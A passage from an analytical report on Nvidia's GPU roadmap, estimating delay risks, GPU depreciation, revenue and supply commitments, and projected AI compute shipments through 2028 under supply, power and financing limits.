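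Some of these technologies can be late without holding up the GPU. Feynman could ship with Vera CPUs, as Nvidia planned in 2025. Customers could run single racks of 144 GPUs over copper until the optical links are ready, and the LP40 is a separate product. But Nvidia can't swap the stacked dies, custom memory or manufacturing process out of a finished design, so a delay in any of them would hold up the GPU. If each had an independent 90 percent chance of being ready on time, the chance of all three being ready would be 73 percent. At 80 percent each, it would be 51 percent. The 90 and 80 percent figures are only illustrative, and Nvidia could still choose a cautious version of each technology, such as a stacked layer of cache.

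A reasonable guess is that Nvidia will ship some Feynman GPUs in late 2028 but sell most of them in 2029, and that the 1,152-GPU system will arrive after the single rack. This guess is based on only four earlier generations, so it could easily be off by a couple of quarters in either direction.

The date Feynman's finished design reaches the factory should be an early sign of whether the chip is on schedule. Nvidia had sent the finished Rubin designs to TSMC by August 2025, about a year before the first racks shipped. On the same timetable, Feynman's design would have to arrive by about the autumn of 2027, or possibly earlier, because stacking adds manufacturing steps.

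### Whether a yearly pace wears out old GPUs sooner

Buyers have a reason to hope that Nvidia doesn't release new GPUs too quickly, since newer chips can shorten the useful life of the ones they own. Companies depreciate GPUs, which means they spread the cost over the years they expect to use them. If a company spends $60 million on GPUs and expects to use them for six years, it records a cost of $10 million a year. If the GPUs are worth using for only three years, the true cost is $20 million a year, and the company has been overstating its profits.

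The investor Michael Burry made this argument in November 2025, putting the real life of AI hardware at two to three years and accusing the large cloud companies of understating depreciation by assuming a longer one. Amazon had already cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five that year, citing the pace of AI development. Huang himself had joked in March 2025 that "you couldn't give Hoppers away" once Blackwell was shipping in volume.

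The case for replacing older machines is strongest where electricity is scarce. According to 郑, Nvidia cites a CoreWeave test in which Vera Rubin produced ten times as many tokens per megawatt as Grace Blackwell on DeepSeek's R1 model. An operator who can't get more power gives up a lot of potential output by keeping older machines running.

Nvidia replied to Burry that its customers depreciate GPUs over four to six years because they use them that long, and that A100s from 2020 were still busy and profitable. Prices have since contradicted Huang's joke. In November 2026, Kress said customers had renewed contracts for Hopper GPUs at up to twice the original rate, and the price of the B300, a Blackwell Ultra GPU, had risen by more than 60 percent since its launch, according to 信報財經新聞's *美股業績丨輝達臨時CEO:Vera Rubin實現爆發式開局*.

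Old GPUs stay in use because their owners have already paid for them. An A100 server draws at most about 0.8 kilowatts per GPU, so at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour the electricity costs between 6 and 7 cents per GPU each hour. Renting out the GPU is worthwhile at any rate comfortably above the cost of electricity and some upkeep. Replacing the server with Vera Rubin would also require liquid cooling and much heavier power equipment, which many older buildings can't support. CoreWeave has signed A100 contracts that run into 2029, nine years after the chip came out, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*.

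Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *The Second Contract*, a financial newsletter, argued that the second rental contract decides what a GPU is worth. Racks rarely move once installed, so the owner and customer negotiate a new price for an hour of computing. The owner will accept any price that beats leaving the rack switched off, and the customer won't pay more than it would cost to produce that hour on its own. CoreWeave's lenders assume that GPUs depreciate evenly to zero over six years, so income from an A100 after its sixth year would be a bonus on that schedule.

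The newsletter also advised checking how much the two parties to a renewal depend on each other. Microsoft provided 67 percent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025 and competes with it, so a renewal between the two wouldn't necessarily show what an outsider would pay.

So far the evidence favors Nvidia over Burry, since GPUs have earned money for longer than three years. But "up to twice" describes only the best renewals, and all these prices come from a period when customers couldn't get enough new chips. The harder test will come when supply catches up with demand. A delay to Kyber or a smaller Rubin Ultra would postpone that test, because the Vera Rubin racks that companies are buying now would face less competition in 2027.

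## What the roadmap implies for the supply of AI compute

Nvidia's roadmap gives the performance of a single GPU or rack, but not how many Nvidia will ship. The supply of compute is the number of racks multiplied by the performance of each, and a rack adds to it only once a data center has electricity for it and an operator keeps it in use. Nvidia could meet every date on its roadmap with a thousand Kyber racks of the announced design, which would provide 14,400 exaflops of 4-bit arithmetic, or with ten thousand, which would provide 144,000.

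### How much Nvidia expects to sell

Nvidia doesn't publish unit counts, so revenue is the best public guide to volume. In the March keynote, Huang forecast at least $1 trillion in revenue from Blackwell and Rubin systems for 2025 through 2027. The company's later guidance already goes well beyond that:

| Fiscal year | Ends in | Revenue | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | January 2026 | $216 billion | reported |
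| 2027 | January 2027 | $424 billion | three reported quarters and a forecast of $130 billion for the fourth |
| 2028 | January 2028 | $741 billion | Nvidia's outlook of about 75 percent growth |

The three-year total is almost $1.4 trillion. According to NVIDIA, data centers brought in $107.6 billion of its $115.8 billion in revenue in the latest quarter, or about 93 percent. At that share, nearly $1.3 trillion of the total should come from data centers.

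Before Nvidia's August results, analysts' average forecast for fiscal 2028 was 44 percent growth (Kyal, *Nvidia postQ*, 2026). Nvidia then forecast 70 percent, which it described on its August call as a supply-constrained figure. In November it raised the forecast to 75 percent, which management attributed to rising demand and more support from suppliers (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds*, 2026). If Nvidia can forecast more sales when its suppliers promise more parts, the supply of parts probably limits its sales more than demand does.

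The forecast for the current quarter is weaker than it looks, because the quarter has 14 weeks instead of 13. Revenue of $130 billion would be 12 percent more than in the previous quarter but only 4 percent more per week. Nvidia usually beats its forecasts, though. In the quarter that ended in October, it took in 7 percent more than the $108 billion it expected. A longer-term forecast also turned out to be too low. In November 2025, executives expected $500 billion of spending on Nvidia's most advanced chips through the end of 2026, according to Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025). That count began in January 2025, and data center revenue for the two years is on course to reach about $590 billion, although this includes some older products.

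Shilov reported that higher costs had led Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy for fiscal 2028, so some of the 75 percent revenue growth may come from higher prices rather than more compute.

### What Nvidia has promised to buy

A chip company reserves parts long before it sells the finished product. Nvidia had $390 billion in supply commitments on 25 October 2026, up from $279 billion three months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return* (2026). Agreements with cloud providers and data center leases came to another $102 billion. In those agreements Nvidia pays for computing capacity, often from companies that buy its chips, so they are better evidence of financing than of how many GPUs it can make.

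Press totals often combine Nvidia's commitments to suppliers and customers. Examples are the headline figure in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* and Shilov's later figure of $540 billion. The $390 billion and $102 billion add up to $492 billion, so Shilov's figure must include about $48 billion of something else. Only the supply commitments are useful for estimating production.

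At Nvidia's gross margin of about 75 percent, revenue of $741 billion would cost roughly $185 billion to produce. The supply commitments would therefore cover about two years of production at the fiscal 2028 rate. According to Kerravala, Kress said the supply agreements run through the end of the decade, so Nvidia has presumably secured most of what it needs for 2027 and a smaller part for later years.

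Nvidia has not yet made the usual regulatory filing for these figures. *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company missed the deadline for its quarterly report after finding material weaknesses in its internal controls, and that PwC's audit opinion on those controls no longer holds. The problem involves senior management's conduct and isn't a direct reason to doubt the revenue or commitments, but the October numbers are best treated as provisional.

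### An estimate for one quarter

Vera Rubin brought in about $20 billion in the quarter that ended in October. Estimating how much compute that represents requires a price per rack, which Nvidia doesn't disclose. Two indirect figures give a plausible range.

The lower figure comes from Huang, who said in October 2025 that the $500 billion would pay for 20 million GPUs. Nvidia was counting each die as a GPU at the time, so this meant 10 million packages at $50,000 each, or $3.6 million for a rack of 72. Most of those packages were from the cheaper Blackwell generation.

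The higher estimate starts from the reported price of $41.6 million for a Kyber rack. A Vera Rubin rack has a quarter as many dies, which suggests a price of $10.4 million. The Next Platform estimated that Nvidia received about $190 billion of the $275 billion to $325 billion that buyers spent on Nvidia-based machines in 2025, or 63 percent of the midpoint. At that rate, Nvidia's share of a $10.4 million rack would be $6.6 million. This is probably too high, because the Kyber rack's Rubin Ultra GPUs have more memory per die than Rubin GPUs.

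| Nvidia's revenue per rack | Racks in the quarter | GPUs | Peak 4-bit compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.6 million | 5,600 | 400,000 | 20,000 exaflops |
| $5.1 million (midpoint) | 3,900 | 280,000 | 14,000 exaflops |
| $6.6 million | 3,000 | 220,000 | 11,000 exaflops |

All three rows assume that the $20 billion paid only for full racks. Some of it may have gone to separate CPUs and network equipment, in which case the true numbers are lower.

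The other $88 billion of data center revenue came mostly from Blackwell. At $3.6 million and 1.08 exaflops per rack, that revenue would correspond to about 26,000 more exaflops. On these figures, Vera Rubin made up 19 percent of data center revenue but about 35 percent of the compute Nvidia shipped.

### Three cases through 2028

The same method gives a rough projection, using fiscal years as stand-ins for the calendar years they mostly cover. It depends on these assumptions:

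- Data centers continue to provide 93 percent of revenue, all of it from racks at the prices above ($5.1 million for Rubin, $3.6 million for Blackwell).
- Rubin brings in $60 billion of the 2026 total, and Rubin and Rubin Ultra together bring in 80 percent of the 2027 total.
- Rubin Ultra provides as much compute per dollar as Rubin.
- Revenue grows by 30 percent in 2028. Nvidia has given no forecast for that year.
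- Feynman makes up 10 percent of 2028 revenue and provides 50 percent more compute per dollar than Rubin.

| Peak 4-bit compute shipped, in exaflops | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The roadmap holds | 140,000 | 430,000 | 660,000 |
| Kyber and the four-die Rubin Ultra don't arrive in 2027 | 140,000 | 410,000 | 660,000 |
| Feynman slips a year | 140,000 | 430,000 | 630,000 |

The delays make little difference. Two-die Rubin Ultras would each need half the silicon and roughly half the packaging area, so the same factories could make about twice as many. The 5 percent loss in the second case is only an allowance for the disruption of changing plans.

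A Feynman delay would reduce the compute Nvidia ships in 2028 by only about 5 percent, because few of the chips would ship that year even on schedule. But in 2029, if Feynman made up only 10 percent of sales instead of 80 percent, Nvidia would ship about a quarter less compute for the same revenue.

Prices and sales volumes matter more than either delay. If Nvidia raised its prices by 10 percent and revenue stayed at the forecast level, the 2027 total would fall to about 390,000 exaflops, a bigger drop than either delay would cause. If revenue did not grow in 2028, that year's total would be about 510,000 exaflops. Memory contracts and power connections therefore matter more to the world's supply of compute through 2028 than whether the Kyber midplane is ready.

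### Why training gains less than the 4-bit figures suggest

A tripling of 4-bit compute in 2027 doesn't mean developers can triple the size of their training runs. The table compares a Blackwell Ultra GPU with a Rubin GPU in different formats, and its last column repeats the projection for each one.

| Arithmetic | Blackwell Ultra (petaflops) | Rubin (petaflops) | Gain per GPU | Growth in compute shipped, 2026 to 2027 |
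|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit, headline figures | 15 | 50 | 3.3 times | 3.0 times |
| 4-bit, dense | 15 | 35 | 2.3 times | 2.4 times |
| 8-bit | 5 | 17.5 | 3.5 times | 3.1 times |
| 16-bit | 2.5 | 4 | 1.6 times | 1.9 times |

The headline comparison uses a sparse figure for Rubin but a dense one for Blackwell Ultra. Using dense figures for both makes the gain almost a third smaller. Training in 16-bit formats gains the least, and the 16-bit compute Nvidia ships would grow barely faster than its revenue.

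Even training in NVFP4 doesn't run entirely in 4 bits. If the 16 percent of linear layers that Nvidia's researchers kept in 16 bits do 16 percent of the arithmetic, the average peak rate on Rubin is

1 ÷ (0.84 ÷ 35 + 0.16 ÷ 4) ≈ 15.6 petaflops,

less than a third of the advertised 50. The 16-bit layers take up more than 60 percent of the time. The same calculation gives 8.3 petaflops for Blackwell Ultra, so the gain is 1.9 times. Large training runs also reach only part of the peak, often less than half, because GPUs wait for memory and for one another.

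Companies that train in 8 bits get a much larger gain, at least on paper. The gain for decode is closer to the 2.4-fold increase in memory bandwidth.

### Checking the estimate against Epoch AI

The research group Epoch AI tracks the world's stock of AI chips in equivalents of the H100, Nvidia's main Hopper GPU. In January 2026 it estimated the total at more than 15 million. It also found that the total had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 and that Nvidia accounted for over 60 percent of it.

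An H100 performs about 2 petaflops of 8-bit arithmetic, so a Rubin GPU is worth almost 9 of them and a Blackwell Ultra 2.5. If Nvidia's part of the stock was 9 million at the end of 2025, the case in which the roadmap holds would lead to these totals:

| | H100 equivalents shipped by Nvidia in the year | Nvidia's total at the end of the year | Growth in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 24 million | 33 million | 3.7 times |
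| 2027 | 75 million | 108 million | 3.3 times |
| 2028 | 116 million | 224 million | 2.1 times |

The growth in 2026 and 2027 is close to Epoch AI's historical rate, which suggests the estimate is about the right size. This match doesn't confirm the rack prices, since moderately different prices would also fit.

Growth slows in 2028 even though Nvidia meets every date, because the stock of compute is much larger by then, Feynman has barely begun to ship, and revenue grows by only 30 percent. To triple the total again that year, Nvidia would have to ship 216 million H100 equivalents, almost three times as many as in 2027. The table does not account for retired GPUs, but this matters little while customers keep renewing contracts for old ones.

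### Wafers, packaging and memory

In November 2025, Nvidia's management cited power, financing, memory and chip manufacturing as constraints, according to a summary by VectorShift, a software company. A year later, Kress still said demand exceeded supply.

**Leading-edge wafers.** A 300-millimeter wafer has room for about 60 dies of the largest size. If 70 percent work, it provides 42, enough for 21 Rubin GPUs. Meeting the 2027 projection would take about 15.6 million Rubin-class dies, or about 370,000 wafers a year (31,000 a month) on TSMC's 3-nanometer process. That is a small part of TSMC's total capacity of around 17 million wafers a year, but most of that capacity is for older processes. Apple, AMD and companies that design their own AI chips also want 3-nanometer wafers, so supply is limited. Nvidia's size and its willingness to commit years ahead should help it get wafers before most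 other customers.

**Advanced packaging.** The projection implies 7.5 million GPU packages in 2026. In mid-2025, Morgan Stanley forecast 595,000 CoWoS wafers for Nvidia in 2026, about 60 percent of world demand. At roughly 15 packages per wafer, that would be enough for 8.9 million packages, fairly close to the projection. The 2027 projection needs about 10.6 million two-die packages, an increase of 40 percent, even though 4-bit compute triples. TSMC can probably manage that. Feynman also needs SoIC stacking. If Nvidia got half of the 50,000 wafers a month that TSMC reportedly plans for, and each wafer provided 42 good two-die stacks, it could make about 12.6 million stacks a year. At four stacks per package, that would supply about 3 million Feynman GPUs, easily enough for a launch year.

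**High-bandwidth memory** looks like the tightest of the three. In August, Nvidia warned of shortages of memory components (Global News, *Nvidia data centre revenue more than doubled to $89B*, 2026). Its $279 billion of supply commitments at the time came mainly from long-term contracts with Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron (정, *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달*, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* puts memory's share at 57 percent.

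Rubin Ultra will make the HBM shortage worse. The announced chip has about 250 GB of HBM per compute die, compared with 144 GB for Rubin, but no more arithmetic throughput per die. At the projected volumes, Nvidia would need about 2.2 million terabytes of HBM in 2026 and 3 million in 2027. If a third of the Rubin-class dies in 2027 went into Rubin Ultra packages, the 2027 figure would rise to 3.6 million. Nvidia could respond by selling more ordinary Rubin GPUs or putting less memory in each Rubin Ultra.

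At an illustrative $15 per gigabyte, $160 billion would buy 10.7 million terabytes, between three and four years of supply at the lower 2027 figure. Some of the money must be for ordinary memory and storage, and higher prices would reduce how much it buys. Still, contracts of this size suggest that Nvidia considers memory the part it most needs to secure. New memory plants take years to build. Micron expects the first wafers from its new Idaho plant in mid-2027, and finished HBM will take longer, so the shortage is unlikely to ease much before 2028.

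A shortage of optical parts would delay the eight-rack systems, but the same racks installed separately would add the same peak compute. Shortages affecting the scale-out network would be more serious, though operators can use ordinary pluggable modules there.

### Electricity and money

Huang told investors in November 2025 that a gigawatt of data center capacity contained about $30 billion of Nvidia equipment in the Blackwell generation, and would probably contain more with Rubin. If the figure is $35 billion per gigawatt for Rubin and later systems, Nvidia's projected sales would need about 13 gigawatts of new capacity in 2026, 20 in 2027 and 26 in 2028.

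That is 59 gigawatts in three years. If the equipment used 70 percent of this on average, it would consume about 360 terawatt-hours a year. In April 2025, the International Energy Agency projected that data centers of all kinds would increase their consumption by about 530 terawatt-hours between 2024 and 2030. Nvidia's systems alone would add two thirds of that in half the time. Either the agency's projection was too low, or Nvidia will sell less in 2028 than 30 percent growth would imply.

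Replacing Blackwell GPUs with Rubin partly relieves this limit because it increases useful compute without a new grid connection, but the older GPUs go out of service unless operators can move them elsewhere. Operators can also install their own gas turbines to avoid waiting for the grid, but they then need to obtain the turbines and fuel.

The money is just as hard to find. Huang has put the cost of a gigawatt at $50 billion to $60 billion, including buildings and power equipment. The 20 gigawatts for 2027 would cost $1 trillion to $1.2 trillion. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together planned about $650 billion of capital spending for 2026, not all of it for AI. Other cloud companies, governments and lenders would have to cover much of the difference.

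Nvidia is already helping to finance its customers. Peddie's *Nvidia financial results for Q2’26–FY’27* describes it as turning from a technology company into a finance company. Nvidia has agreed to provide up to $105 billion of credit support for an OpenAI campus in Ohio, along with other support for companies that rent out GPUs. This lets customers borrow more cheaply and build sooner. But if a customer ran out of money, Nvidia would lose chip sales and also be responsible for part of the customer's debts. In November, Moody's kept Nvidia's high credit rating but lowered the outlook from positive to stable, EconoTimes reported.

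The limits probably bind in this order:

| Year | Most likely main limit | Also important |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | memory | 3-nanometer wafers, packaging |
| 2027 | memory | power at individual sites, financing |
| 2028 | power and financing | stacking and custom memory, for Feynman only |

Nvidia's warnings directly support the 2026 row. The 2027 row is inferred from the size of the memory contracts and the time needed to build new plants. The 2028 row is the least certain, because a new memory plant could be late or a government could speed up grid connections.

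### Google, Amazon and AMD

Epoch AI's estimate leaves almost 40 percent of the stock to other companies. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centers and rent them to customers, while AMD sells GPUs much as Nvidia does. These are the makers' own specifications:

| Chip | 8-bit arithmetic (petaflops) | HBM | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin | 17.5 | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s |
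| AMD MI455X | 20 | 432 GB | 19.6 TB/s |
| Google Ironwood TPU | 4.6 | 192 GB | 7.4 TB/s |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 2.5 | 144 GB | 4.9 TB/s |

On paper, AMD's chip is slightly ahead of Rubin. Google's and Amazon's chips are much smaller, but they can be competitive if they cost less per unit of work. Google also joins up to 9,216 Ironwood chips with its own fast links, more than the 1,152 GPUs Nvidia plans for 2028. However, each chip in Google's network connects directly to only a few neighbors, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable.

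A delay at Nvidia would therefore not reduce the world's supply by the same amount, because customers could buy more from AMD or rent more TPUs. But all four companies depend on the same three memory makers, and mostly on TSMC for manufacturing and packaging. Rivals can use any wafers or HBM that Nvidia frees up, and they have less available when Nvidia reserves more. Nvidia's $390 billion of supply commitments add to the world's compute only to the extent that they lead suppliers to build more capacity, and otherwise affect only who gets the chips.

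### What the frontier labs have ordered

AI labs usually rent capacity from cloud companies and rarely buy racks directly. They announce this capacity in gigawatts or dollars rather than chips. OpenAI has agreements with several chip companies. In September 2025, it signed a letter of intent with Nvidia for at least 10 gigawatts of systems. In October, it agreed to use 6 gigawatts of AMD GPUs and to develop 10 gigawatts of its own chips with Broadcom. Its February 2026 funding announcement included 3 gigawatts of Nvidia inference capacity and 2 gigawatts of training capacity on Vera Rubin.

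At $35 billion per gigawatt, those 5 gigawatts would bring Nvidia $175 billion. This is about a third of the Rubin-class revenue projected for 2027, although the deliveries will probably take longer than a year. The deliveries would total about 34,000 racks, with a combined peak of about 120,000 exaflops in 4-bit arithmetic.

Anthropic relies on several suppliers too. In October 2025 it announced plans to use up to one million of Google's TPUs, with well over a gigawatt of capacity to come online in 2026. The following month it committed to buy $30 billion of Microsoft cloud capacity running on Nvidia systems, with an option for up to a gigawatt. It also trains models on Amazon's Trainium chips. Meta agreed in February 2026 to deploy up to 6 gigawatts of AMD GPUs.

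Adding up these announcements would overstate demand. A letter of intent isn't a purchase, "up to" sets a maximum, and the same machines can appear both in a lab's announcement and in its cloud provider's orders. Many of the agreements also extend past 2028. The announcements are good evidence that the labs want more compute than they have, but weaker evidence that the labs will be able to pay for all of it.

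### Continued growth or a slowdown

There is a strong case that growth will stay fast in 2027. Nvidia has reserved parts for roughly two years of production, its forecasts have tended to be too low, and Rubin provides more compute per dollar than Blackwell whatever happens to Kyber. Even if revenue grew by only the 44 percent analysts expected in August, the 2027 projection would be about 350,000 exaflops, two and a half times the 2026 figure.

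The case for a slowdown is stronger from 2028 on. Nvidia's executives have talked about AI infrastructure spending reaching $3 trillion to $4 trillion a year by the end of the decade. At $55 billion per gigawatt, that would mean building 55 to 73 gigawatts a year, about as much as Nvidia's projected sales would require from 2026 through 2028 combined. Power companies would have to expand much faster than they have planned, and AI companies would need enough revenue to justify the spending.

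The effects of a slowdown would depend on its cause. If power or memory runs short while demand stays high, prices will rise, older GPUs will stay in use, and the labs with the most money will get most of the new chips. A late Feynman would then matter a great deal, because operators short of power need more output from each megawatt. If financing fails, orders will fall and chips will become cheap, which would hurt Nvidia and its lenders but help any lab that still has cash. Many customers would postpone buying Feynman anyway, so a delay would matter less.

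Most likely, the stock of AI compute will roughly triple in 2027 and then double in 2028, while 16-bit training compute will grow much more slowly in both years. The 2028 figure could easily be wrong by half in either direction, mostly because nobody outside Nvidia knows how much it expects to sell that year.
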